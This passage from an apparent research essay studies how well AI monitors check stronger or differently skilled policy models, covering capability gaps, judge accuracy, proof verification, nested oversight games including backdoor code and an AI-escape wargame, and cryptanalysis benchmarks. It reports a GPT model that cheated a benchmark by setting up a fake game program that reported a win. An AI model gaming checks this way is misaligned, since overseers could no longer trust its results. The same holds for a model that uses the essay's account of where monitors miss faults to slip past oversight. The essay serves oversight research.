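For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the mathematics value is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99, and the puzzle value is (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the two values, which is about 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro's values are 2.29 for mathematics and 0.47 for puzzles, so its index is 0.91. The index fell because the newer model improved much more at puzzles than at mathematics.

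An index of 0 means that a model is equally far above or below people on every task. To compare a monitor with a policy model instead, a developer could subtract the monitor's values from the policy model's:

$$z_i^P - z_i^M = \frac{x_i^P - x_i^M}{\sigma_i}$$

If neither value is clipped, subtracting one model's score from the other's cancels the human average and gives the local gap in human standard deviations. If Gemini 2.5 Pro were monitoring Gemini 3 Pro, it would be 0.30 standard deviations behind in mathematics and 1.49 behind in visual puzzles. The standard deviation of these two gaps, 0.60, would be a two-model jaggedness index, which measures how unevenly the monitor's skills match those of the policy model. A developer would still need the individual gaps, because the standard deviation doesn't distinguish a domain where the monitor is far ahead from one where it is far behind.

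Human scores are also a poor unit for the most worrying skills. Almost no adults can break a modern cipher, so the human average and standard deviation on such a task would both be close to zero. Any model with a little skill would then be far beyond the limit and get a 3, so the gap between a policy model and a monitor with very different abilities could appear to be zero. Morris and colleagues suggest comparing models with human experts on practical skills that matter for safety. This would help until both models were well beyond the experts. A two-model measure could avoid the problem by using the spread among current AI models as its unit.

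### A pair of models with the same overall score

Near-ties are becoming common among the best models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a shrinking gap between them. For example, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on September 3, 2026 (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-6 Astra*), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 53 at their highest settings on version 4.3 of Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported on September 9 that they also tied at 62 on a separate index for coding agents, so a developer comparing their general and coding scores would have found no difference.

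Single tests tell them apart. Artificial Analysis (2026) compared them on reasoning about long professional documents, and Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* lists their scores by industry. The software company Vellum compared their results in mathematics and science, drawing on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch announcement. These are some of the largest differences:

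| Test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 | Astra's lead | Lead in Elo | Source and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific work in a terminal | 64.6% | 52.6% | 12.0 | 86 | Vellum, September 2026 |
| FrontierMath, hardest tier | 97.6% | 87.8% | 9.8 | 301 | Vellum, September 2026 |
| Business workflows fully completed | 41.6% | 32.1% | 9.5 | 71 | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
| General work in a terminal | 59.1% | 52.0% | 7.1 | 50 | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
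| Document reasoning | 33.2% | 26.2% | 7.0 | 58 | Artificial Analysis, September 2026 |
| Healthcare index | 52 | 58 | −6 | – | Artificial Analysis, autumn 2026 |

The Elo column treats each test as an opponent that both models play. A model that passes 59.1% of tasks has odds of 59.1 to 40.9, and the lead is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of the two models' odds. The healthcare index isn't a pass rate, so it has no Elo figure. The conversion is rough, but it allows a comparison with the standard deviation of 100 Elo assumed earlier. The leads are between 50 and 86 Elo, except on FrontierMath. A monitor that far behind would win between 38% and 43% of contests.

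Some of these differences could easily be luck. The general terminal test has 66 tasks, and each model tried every task three times, so the percentages correspond to 117 and 103 passes out of 198. If the attempts were independent, two equally good models would differ by that much about one time in six. The FrontierMath percentages correspond to 40 and 36 correct answers out of 41, so the large Elo lead may come from four problems. Astra's own score on document reasoning was 31% in the results Artificial Analysis published five days later.

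The 9.5-point workflow difference is much harder to attribute to chance. With 657 tasks, equally good models would differ by that much less than once in a thousand comparisons. Choosing the largest gaps from a long list of tests makes it more likely that some arose by chance, but probably not enough to explain this one.

Claude Fable 5.1 leads in healthcare and also in strategy and operations, where it scored 60 to Astra's 57. Artificial Analysis also found it ahead on a test of scientific coding and a test of long office projects. Which model would be the weaker monitor therefore depends on the work. Fable would be weaker when checking Astra's business workflows, and Astra would be weaker when checking Fable's healthcare work.

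Whether these two models are comparable depends on the index. *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) gives a 99% probability that Astra is the more capable of the two on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

A developer who relied on Epoch's figures would conclude that Astra is more capable than Fable overall, and that this explains part of its lead on the technical tests. But it can't explain why Fable does better on some tests.

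## How much skill a monitor needs to check work it could not do

Anyone can check a finished sudoku, even if they couldn't have solved it, by confirming that every row, column and box contains each digit once. A long mathematical proof can be much harder to check, because one step may not follow from the steps before it, and a reader who doesn't know the subject could easily miss that.

The argument that comparable monitors are dangerous assumes that most bad outputs are more like flawed proofs than wrong sudokus.

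A completed sudoku is easy to check because a short test shows whether it is right. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the similar example of factoring. Finding the prime factors of a large number can be extremely hard, but multiplying them together immediately shows whether they are right. When no such test exists, a monitor may have to work out the answer itself.

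### Judges that have to solve the problem first

*Competence, Not Accuracy* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) studies AI judges (models that grade answers) that have no answer key. It treats the judge as a hidden solver that works out its own answer and approves the one it is grading if the two match.

Suppose a question has *k* possible answers, the judge solves it with probability *c*, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong options. It then approves a correct answer with probability *c*. It approves a wrong answer only if it happens to make the same mistake, which has a probability of (1 − *c*)/(*k* − 1). The AUC, which is now the chance that the judge scores a random correct answer above a random wrong one, is

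$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + c - \frac{1-c}{k-1}\right)$$

A judge that guesses among four options has a *c* of 25% and an AUC of 50%, so its grades are worthless. The formula gives an upper limit, because random noise in the grades lowers the AUC, and so does a tendency to make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answers. Chen and colleagues compared this limit with the performance of Claude Sonnet on three kinds of question:

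| Questions | Possible answers | Judge solves | Predicted limit | Measured AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research mathematics | 5 | 26.7% | 54.2% | 48.9% |
| Factual questions | Unlimited | 56.7% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| Graduate-level science | 4 | 62.6% | 75.1% | 73.5% |

In research mathematics, Sonnet barely beat guessing when it answered the questions, and its grades were no better than chance. DeepSeek-V4-flash also graded poorly where it could solve few questions. It solved 73% of the science questions and graded them with an AUC of 76%, but it solved only 8% of the mathematics questions and graded them with an AUC of 31%.

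The smaller Claude Haiku exceeded the predicted limit on the science questions, with an AUC of 79% rather than 69%. Reading somebody else's reasoning may have helped it solve questions it would otherwise have failed. Its score may also be high because the science figures don't adjust for difficulty. A judge that gives high marks to every answer to an easy question and low marks to every answer to a hard one will score well, because most answers to easy questions are correct. On the factual questions, Sonnet's AUC fell from 85.5% to 73.5% when Chen and colleagues compared only answers to the same question.

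Benchmark scores can also exaggerate the skill a judge brings to grading. Sonnet's accuracy on the science questions was 84% when Chen and colleagues excluded the questions on which it ran out of room before answering, but 62.6% when they counted those as failures.

Chen and colleagues deliberately limit their model to questions with a single right answer and no easy test, such as checking that the units make sense. Within those limits, a monitor that can't do the work also can't grade it, but this doesn't prove that checking is always as hard as solving.

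### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

A more direct test is to compare how well a judge grades tasks it can do and tasks it can't. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a judge chose between two revisions of a flawed answer, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The revision that used the feedback should always have been better. The judge picked it 87.7% of the time when it could have made the improvement unaided, and 72.2% of the time when it couldn't. Guessing would give 50%, so the judge's advantage over chance was about two-fifths smaller on improvements it couldn't have made itself.

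In *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026) found a much larger drop when models had to name the first wrong step in a solution, or say there was none. On competition mathematics, GPT-5 correctly assessed 70.5% of the solutions when it had solved the problem itself, and 24.6% when it hadn't. These figures are weak evidence, because GPT-5 solved only 30.5% of the problems, which is implausibly low for that model. The scoring may also have rejected good diagnoses, because the answer key numbers steps from zero. In one example, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the human graders had found, but called it step 3 instead of step 2.

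*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) points out that a judge can agree well with human graders overall and still do badly on the questions it can't answer. The paper's remedy is to give the judge a correct answer written by a person. With good reference answers, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B agreed with human graders more closely than the stronger GPT-4o did with reference answers written by a model.

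### Checking olympiad proofs

Proofs are a harder test because a solution can reach the right result through a bad step. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had experts grade 1,860 steps from 200 solutions to recent competition problems, most of them olympiad proofs. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the solutions. The researchers then tested 29 models as monitors on the same steps.

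GPT-5 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 86.5%. GPT-4.1 scored 56.2%, and its published scores imply that it passed about 98% of the good steps but flagged only 14% of the bad ones. Weak monitors generally failed by approving almost everything. In practice that would be easy to overlook, because such a monitor raises few false alarms for programmers to complain about.

A model that was bad at writing proofs could still be useful for checking them, though. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions were entirely correct, but its balanced accuracy was 78.2% when it judged whether whole solutions were correct.

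Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, found a similarly modest penalty for weaker models. They compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models on olympiad proofs that human experts had graded. Average balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Nearly all of the difference came from flawed proofs that the smaller models accepted. On average, their miss rate on flawed proofs was 13.3 percentage points higher, while their false alarm rate differed by only 1.1 points.

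The smaller models often repeated the proof's bad reasoning as if it were sound, or invented a missing argument and credited the proof with it. Naik and colleagues used a coding agent to search for prompts that would prevent this. One of the resulting prompts is an instruction to try to repair the proof and to reject it if it needs any repairs. With 12 such prompts, GPT-OSS-120B found the real error in all but 3 of 140 flawed proofs.

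That result is inflated, because the agent had tuned the prompts on those same proofs and one success in 12 attempts was enough. Some of the prompts also rejected many correct proofs. But when Naik and colleagues combined the verdicts from a revised set of prompts by vote, the balanced accuracy of Qwen3.5-35B rose from 75.5% to 85.2% on a separate collection of proofs. Poor instructions therefore explained much of the apparent lack of mathematical skill. Some of the lack was probably real, since the original 12 prompts found 137 of the 140 errors with GPT-OSS-120B and only 90 with Qwen3.5-35B.

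### Stronger models make mistakes that are harder to spot

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 models as both solvers and monitors on more than 4,400 questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Overall, models that were better at solving were also better at checking. The correlation was strongest, above 0.9, on questions of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, the monitors' balanced accuracy levelled off at around 65% as their solving skill increased.

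The monitors often wrote their own solution and compared it with the one they had to check, like the hidden solver in Chen and colleagues' model. This went wrong on hard problems, where the monitor had made a mistake in its own solution in 39.1% of the cases in which it rejected a correct answer.

The share of errors a monitor caught also depended heavily on the skill of the model that wrote the answer. As a monitor in mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong answers written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious slips, while strong models more often made one early mistake, such as forgetting a case, and then reasoned consistently from it.

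This supports measuring the local gap rather than the monitor's skill alone. It also contrasts with the backdoor game, where working backdoors from stronger models were no harder to detect, perhaps because they were so simple. All the other evidence concerns honest mistakes, and faults that a policy model deliberately hid from its monitor might be harder to catch.

### How oversight changes with general skill

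Engels and colleagues propose a general shape for the relationship between a model's overall ability and its skill at one task. At first the line is flat, because below some minimum a little more general skill doesn't help. A toddler loses every game of chess, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler. Then the line rises. Finally it becomes flat again, once the model does the task as well as possible. In symbols, with *C* for general capability as before,

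$$f_d(C) = \begin{cases} L & \text{if } C \le C_1 \\ L + \alpha\,(C - C_1) & \text{if } C_1 < C < C_2 \\ H & \text{if } C \ge C_2 \end{cases}$$

Here *L* and *H* are the lowest and highest ratings, and *α* is the slope, the number of rating points a model gains in the task for each point of general skill. Any competent model is on the upper flat part for checking a sudoku. All three parts appeared when Engels and colleagues had models write programs to play a simple counting game.

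They then tested four games, including the backdoor game, and rated each model separately as overseer and opponent. They measured general skill with ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer.

| Game | What the overseer does | Overseer's rating as general skill rises | Opponent's rating as general skill rises | Overseer's success from 400 points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
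| Mafia | Five villagers vote to find a hidden killer | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A monitor looks for a backdoor in a program | Nearly flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | A monitor tries to stop an AI escaping from a fictional company | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

The Backdoor Code result is the most worrying for code review, because extra general skill helped the attackers far more than the monitors. The Debate result is much weaker than it looks, because 51.7% is barely above the 50% a judge would get by picking sides at random. The Debate line also rises on these questions but was mostly flat on one of the other three question sets.

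The success rates in the last column are calculated, not measured in games between models 400 points apart. The calculation assumes nested oversight, in which a weak trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step.

Adding steps can help or hurt. Suppose each point of general skill is worth one point in the game. If the game favors neither side, a monitor that is 400 points behind has a 9% chance of winning in a single step. Two steps of 200 points give 24% × 24%, or about 6%. But if the game gives monitors a 300-point advantage, one step gives a 36% chance and two give 64% × 64%, or 41%. The rates in the table use the best number of steps for each game.

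They are also extrapolations from models that are now old. Engels and colleagues ran most of the games between February and April 2025. Their highest-rated model, a version of GPT-4o, was only 274 Arena points ahead of the weakest, so even a gap of 400 lies outside their data. The slopes could be quite different for current models.

### Two models with the same general skill

These curves leave out the main concern about comparable monitors. They base skill at a task on general skill alone, so all models with the same general rating get the same monitoring rating.

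Real models are scattered around the fitted lines. Engels and colleagues suggest that some of the scatter in the counting game comes from flaws in the Arena ratings. But some of it could come from genuine domain residuals. For two models with the same general capability *C*, the earlier formula for the local gap becomes

$$g_d = \left[f_d^P(C) - f_d^M(C)\right] + \left[r_d^P - r_d^M\right]$$

Attacking and monitoring now have separate curves, so the first bracket measures how much the task favors the policy model. The bracket is zero if the task favors neither side. In that case, a policy model with a residual of +100 and a monitor with a residual of −100 have a local gap of 200 points, and the monitor wins about 24% of the time even though the two have the same general skill. If the task favored the monitor by 200 points, the two effects would cancel and the monitor would win half the time.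 If the task favored the policy model by 100 points, the monitor would win only 15% of the time.

A 200-point difference between two leading models would be large. Most of the differences between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in the previous section were under 100 points.

A developer could try to compensate by choosing a monitor with more general skill. The extra skill needed is the residual difference divided by the slope of the monitor's curve, so with a slope of 0.5, making up 200 points would take 400 points of general skill. In Backdoor Code, the monitors' line was nearly flat, so even a monitor with much more general skill would barely help. On the upper flat part of the curve, however, the residuals should disappear, since every model there already does the task as well as possible.

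### When the monitor lacks information or instructions

A monitor can also fail at a task that requires almost no skill. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, studied an AI service that might accidentally show one customer another's personal data. A monitor reads a session and decides whether to release the reply. If a customer asks for their blood type and the reply is "O+", nothing in the session shows whose blood type that is, so no monitor, however capable, could tell whether the reply reveals another customer's data.

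The limit depends on how different good and bad outputs look. Total variation distance measures this. It is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes:

$$\text{TV}(P_0, P_1) = \max_A \left| P_1(A) - P_0(A) \right|$$

Here $P_0$ describes what the monitor sees when there is no leak, and $P_1$ what it sees when there is one. The distance is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap.

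Suppose a monitor flags every output in some set *A*. Its detection rate is $P_1(A)$ and its false alarm rate is $P_0(A)$, so its balanced accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left[P_1(A) + 1 - P_0(A)\right] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\left[P_1(A) - P_0(A)\right] \le \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\text{TV}(P_0, P_1)$$

Suppose customers ask for their delivery address. Clean replies always give an address, while 30% of leaks give a blood type and the other 70% give somebody else's address. The total variation distance is 0.3, so no monitor can have a balanced accuracy above 65%. A monitor reaches that limit by flagging every blood type, which catches 30% of the leaks without false alarms.

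Xu splits a monitor's shortfall from 100% into three parts:

$$1 - \text{BA} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} - \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}}_{\text{irreducible}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{TV} - \text{TV}_K\right)}_{\text{knowledge}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\text{TV}_K - \text{BA}}_{\text{utilization}}$$

BA is the monitor's balanced accuracy, and $\text{TV}_K$ is the largest difference that a monitor could exploit using only its own knowledge. The irreducible part is information missing from the input. The knowledge part is information in the input that this monitor lacks the knowledge to interpret. The utilization part is information that the monitor could have recognized but didn't.

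Xu tested nine models, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on 40 kinds of personal data. When a leaked value was of the same kind as the customer's own, the models scored about 50%, the best possible result. When every leaked value was of the wrong kind, like a blood type in place of an address, a 20-line program that checked whether the value was of the right kind scored 100%. The models averaged 60.9%, and the best scored 70%.

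All 39.1 points of that shortfall are in the utilization part, because the models are certainly able to recognize that O+ isn't an address. Xu then added an instruction to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. In the seven models tested with and without it, average balanced accuracy rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. The instruction made no difference where the leaked and genuine values were indistinguishable, as the limit requires.

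A further experiment varied what the monitor could see. In some tests it saw the same request run twice, with a different customer's data in the system each time. If the reply changes between runs, it depends on data it shouldn't. These are the average scores, with and without a rule telling the monitor what to compare:

| What the monitor sees | No rule | With rule |
|---|---|---|
| One run | 50.5% | 50.4% |
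| Two runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| One run and the customer's true value | 68.2% | 100% |

In the test with one run and a rule, the monitor had to predict the second run. Its prediction matched the real reply only 1.2% of the time. When it was wrong, it had usually repeated the value it had already seen.

Xu concludes that the shortfall is mostly not due to a lack of capability. This is convincing for these tests but doesn't extend to critical domains. A 20-line program can do the task perfectly, so the tests reveal little about what happens when a monitor has too little skill. Xu found no link between the models' general capability and their scores, but nine models are too few to detect any but a strong link. Another 16.2 points remained unexplained after the instruction.

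A large part of a security expert's skill is knowing what to look for in a program, usually without being told. Instructions can give a monitor this knowledge only if somebody can write it down in advance.

### Working out what a weak monitor needs

A low detection rate in one domain therefore doesn't prove that a monitor lacks skill there. A developer can find out more by changing one thing at a time and testing the monitor again on the same outputs. The results should differ according to what is missing:

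| Change | If skill is missing | If information is missing | If instructions are missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the monitor what to check | Little improvement | No improvement | Large improvement |
| Show it evidence that wasn't in its input | Little improvement | Large improvement, if it knows how to use the evidence | Little improvement |
| Use a monitor that is better in the domain, with the same input and instructions | Large improvement | No improvement | Some improvement, if the new monitor knows what to check |

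Suppose the monitor keeps approving changes that weaken a program's encryption. If it starts catching them when the developer tells it to examine how the program creates its keys, it already had enough skill. If the fault is in a file the monitor never saw, even a cryptographer would miss it, and the developer should show the monitor more of the code. If the monitor has the right file and clear instructions but still approves the changes, while a model with better cryptographic skills rejects them, the monitor lacks the skill it needs.

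Krumdick and colleagues improved their judges by supplying correct answers. These made up for a lack of skill rather than missing information, because a sufficiently skilled judge would have worked them out itself. A second run of the same request does supply missing information, because no amount of skill lets a monitor work out what that run would contain. To tell whether a monitor lacks skill or information, the developer can ask whether an expert with exactly the same input would have caught the fault.

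It also helps to include some good and bad outputs that look identical to the monitor. If the monitor scores above chance on these, the test must contain an unintended clue to the answer. Xu's first set of tests had this fault, although two leading models had checked the tests and approved all 40 categories. In 25 of 28 comparable pairs, the other customer's value was the larger or later one, so a monitor could score well just by flagging large values.

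The developer should also test changes in combination. In Xu's experiment, the comparison rule was useless with a single run, and a second run without the rule raised the score only to 65.8%. Using both raised it to 90%. A developer who tested each change only separately would have discarded the rule.

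## Uneven skill in cryptography

A cipher scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. Browsers use signatures to confirm that a website is genuine. Cryptanalysis is the search for weaknesses in such schemes, such as a way to recover the key with much less work than trying every possible key.

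Many ciphers repeat the same scrambling step, called a round. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), the most widely used cipher of this type, has 10 rounds in the version with the shortest key. Nobody is close to breaking the full cipher, so cryptanalysts study reduced-round variants, which repeat the step fewer times. Each extra round makes the cipher much harder to break. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) puts the best known attacks on AES at roughly $2^{16}$ operations for five rounds, $2^{40}$ for six and $2^{100}$ for seven. A laptop can run the five-round attack almost instantly, while the seven-round attack would take far too long on any existing computer.

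If a coding agent cut AES from 10 rounds to 6 to make a program faster, the program would still encrypt and decrypt its own messages correctly. A monitor that didn't know how much the missing rounds matter might approve the change as a harmless optimization. A monitor checking a research agent has a harder job, because it may have to judge whether the security argument for a new scheme is sound. Cryptography is a critical domain because a single break affects every system that uses the scheme and can expose messages recorded years earlier.

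### Five models and 191 schemes

Fluri and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, collected 191 schemes, mostly entrants to four competitions held by NIST, the US standards agency. Practical attacks on 49 of them were already public. For nearly all of the other 142, the researchers found no practical attack in the literature, so they added three weakened versions of each: easy, medium and hard.

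A model proves it has broken a scheme by winning a security game. A separate program holds the secret key and answers only the questions a real attacker could ask. The model writes an attack script, which has to win again against fresh secrets. In games that a guesser would win half the time, the script has to win at least 17 out of 20, which would happen by luck about once in 800 attempts. No human has to judge the attack. In an earlier version of the benchmark, though, a GPT model cheated by setting up a fake copy of the game program that reported a win, and the checker accepted it.

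Five models had two attempts at each task, with two hours per attempt. Fluri and colleagues also ran several older Claude models on the 49 schemes with known attacks. The table sets the results beside the general index from Epoch AI in the same summer:

| Model | General index | Broken, of 49 with known attacks | Broken in any version, of the other 142 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 142.9 | 0 | – |
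| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 146.9 | 9 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 152.7 | 32 | 24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 153.4 | 34 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 155.6 | 30 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.3 | 34 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 158.3 | 36 | 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 158.6 | 37 | 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | – | 37 | 29 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | – | 42 | 61 |

The general index predicts results well on the schemes with known attacks. The results also resemble the curve that Engels and colleagues proposed, which starts near zero, rises steeply and then becomes much flatter.

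The models differ more on the other 142 schemes. The strongest of the five broke 1.3 times as many schemes as the weakest in the first group and 2.5 times as many in the second. Part of this increase is a ceiling effect, since no model can break more than 49 schemes in the first group. In Elo terms, Mythos 5's lead over GLM-5.2 grows only from 201 to 227 points.

The growth is clearer in genuine cryptanalysis, excluding wins from programming bugs or from mistakes in how the researchers had weakened a scheme. On the easy versions, Mythos 5 broke 38 schemes this way and Opus 4.8, the next best, broke 21, a lead of 130 Elo. On the hard versions, Mythos 5 broke about eight and the others about one each, a lead of roughly 370 Elo, although the small counts make this figure very uncertain.

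### General superiority or a cryptographic residual

Some of Mythos 5's lead must come from being a stronger model in general. We can roughly estimate how much by assuming that its general index equals the 161.0 scored by Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class. Mythos 5 would then be 2.7 points above Opus 4.8. Opus is 5.6 points above GLM-5.2 and leads it by 96 Elo on the 142 harder schemes, so 2.7 points should correspond to about 47 Elo. Mythos 5 actually led Opus by 132 Elo, which leaves about 85 Elo for the difference in their cryptographic residuals. The same calculation with GPT-5.5 in place of Opus leaves about 150.

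These figures are imprecise because Epoch's uncertainty range for each model is about 10 points wide. They suggest only that general capability doesn't explain the whole lead.

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are a better example of comparable models, since their general scores are only 0.4 points apart. Opus leads by 40 Elo on the harder schemes, but that could easily be luck, so the benchmark doesn't show a large gap in cryptographic skill between them. They did fail on different schemes, however. Opus missed three schemes that the other models broke by forging a message, because it chose a harder game than it needed to. It also broke one scheme that GPT-5.5 did not.

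Cryptography also involves several different skills. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu et al., 2026) tested 17 models, mostly from 2025, on multiple-choice questions, proofs and practical challenges in which the model had to exploit a flawed encryption program. The best models beat human experts on the multiple-choice questions, and OpenAI's o3 got only 3 of the 135 wrong. The best models also came close to the experts on the proofs, but did much worse on the practical challenges. Newer models are far better at practical attacks, but a developer could still test a monitor with exam questions and wrongly conclude that it could find a flaw in a real scheme.

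### Recognizing a weakness without exploiting it

A monitor only has to detect that a scheme is weak. It doesn't need to write a working attack, which is the skill on which the models in the benchmark differed most. Fluri and colleagues read the models' work and concluded that all five mostly identified the same weaknesses, and that the ranking depended on which could turn a weakness into working code.

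An experiment with more time supports this. With sixteen hours per task instead of two, Mythos 5 broke 47 of the 49 schemes with known attacks and 75 of the other 142, which were harder. It had not broken 57 of those 75 in two hours, but it had already found the weakness in about 49 of them. The number of schemes a model breaks therefore probably overstates how far behind it would be as a monitor.

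Fluri and colleagues also gave three models a description of the known attack on each of the 49 schemes. Opus 4.8 went from breaking 36 schemes to breaking 45, while Mythos 5 went only from 42 to 44, so Opus no longer trailed. Opus seems to have lacked direction more than mathematical skill, which is good news for a developer who can tell a monitor what to look for. But the models never opened the description for close to half of the schemes they broke in this test, so some of the improvement must have come from having another try.

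Finding other weaknesses requires an insight that most of the models didn't have. The designers of KINDI, a scheme for exchanging keys, had published a proof that it was secure without a standard safeguard, but one step in the proof was false. Mythos 5 found the error and recovered the secret key, while the other four models worked on the same scheme and missed it. A monitor reviewing a proposal to adopt KINDI would have seen a published proof supporting the scheme.

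The results on full-strength schemes are the most relevant to code review. The five models together broke 14 of these schemes, 10 of them through programming mistakes in the designers' own code, such as skipping part of a message. Even in this work, which is close to ordinary code review, the weakest model, GLM-5.2, broke 6 schemes while Mythos 5 broke 12.

A monitor might also have the skill but refuse to use it. Fluri and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.6 or Claude Fable 5, because the models' safeguards blocked the work. A monitor with similar safeguards might refuse to analyze a suspicious change to a cipher.

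### The cost of checking HAWK and AES

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks by Claude Mythos Preview. The first was on HAWK, a signature scheme in the third round of a NIST competition. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. For a small version of HAWK that its designers had provided as a challenge, the attack reduced the number of operations needed to recover a key from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$, a factor of 67 million. For the two larger versions, The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimates fell from $2^{150}$ and $2^{288}$ to $2^{108}$ and $2^{182}$, so both remain impractical to attack. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and the attack doesn't work on other NIST candidates. The designers withdrew the scheme.

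The second attack, which also cost about $100,000, was on a seven-round variant of AES. It is between 200 and 800 times faster than the best earlier attack of its kind. The blog Cryptography Engineering points out that it still needs $2^{89}$ operations and requires the victim to first encrypt $2^{105}$ messages chosen by the attacker. The full 10-round cipher is unaffected.

Anyone could check the HAWK result by running the code and seeing whether it recovered a key, but the AES attack can't be run, so the only way to check it is to follow the argument. Mythos Preview took a week to find the attack, and two researchers then took nearly a month to become confident it was right. In factoring, by contrast, checking an answer is much faster than finding it.

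The two researchers were much like a monitor that scores well overall but is weak in one domain. They weren't experts in cryptography, and researchers at Anthropic spent several hundred hours learning enough of it to check the claim and write the paper. Experts might have been faster, so the month reflects the gap in their skills as well as the difficulty of the result. But expertise doesn't remove the problem. Cryptography Engineering was still unsure whether the speedup would hold up once somebody worked out every detail, and warned that models are better at producing results that look real than real ones.

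Anthropic is more confident in a later attack on 13 of the 24 rounds of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because researchers can choose a random key and watch the attack recover it.

Even a monitor with the same skills as the policy model could have misjudged these attacks. Two copies of Mythos Preview worked on the central idea of the HAWK attack, and one rejected it as infeasible before the other made it work. On AES, the model at first concluded there was nothing left to find, and a researcher had to prompt it repeatedly to continue. A monitor that reached the same conclusion might have flagged the genuine attack as an error.

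### The lattice papers

ML-KEM and ML-DSA are NIST standards for exchanging keys and signing messages. They are designed to remain secure against quantum computers, which could break many older schemes. According to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025), post-quantum encryption protected most of the human web traffic through the company's network by October 2025.

Both standards rely on hard problems about lattices, which are grids of points in many dimensions. Their lattices are "structured", with an extra algebraic pattern that makes the schemes more efficient. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published four papers on lattice problems with results from an unreleased Claude model. One contains a quantum algorithm that solves some of the problems behind the two standards faster than any earlier method for keys far larger than those in use, but is much slower than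 existing attacks at real key sizes. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the result "a limited signal" that structured lattices could have other weaknesses. The other three papers increased the company's confidence in unstructured lattices.

Gigazine's *Anthropicが未公開のClaudeで次世代暗号技術の安全性に疑問を投げかける数学的な研究成果を発表* (2026) reports that the papers came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. These proofs establish that the theorems are correct, but not what they mean for the keys that people use. Anthropic shared the mathematics with several cryptographers on November 16, two weeks before publication, according to Coin Insider's *Anthropic's AI-Discovered Quantum Attack Poses No Immediate Threat to Current Encryption*.

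An independent panel of 21 cryptographers then estimated that breaking today's standards with this attack would take a "galactic" number of quantum operations, one with at least 302 digits, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). The panel expects improvements to the attack but recommends that organizations continue moving to post-quantum encryption. The attack does not affect RSA, an older method still common on the internet. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), one reviewer nevertheless called the result a surprise "as a theoretical matter".

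### The agencies' statement of December 2

Two days after the lattice papers, the National Security Agency and two other US agencies announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) notes that the agencies didn't name the affected systems.

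In a joint statement with Anthropic, OpenAI said that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. These discoveries are unrelated to the lattice papers, and NIST's post-quantum standards don't share the weaknesses. Both companies plan to move their systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, years earlier than they had intended. They are keeping their methods secret, so outsiders can't judge how serious the weaknesses are.

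### What an earlier monitor might have understood

We can only infer how a monitor chosen before these discoveries would have judged them, because the published results measure how well models break schemes, not how well they review such work.

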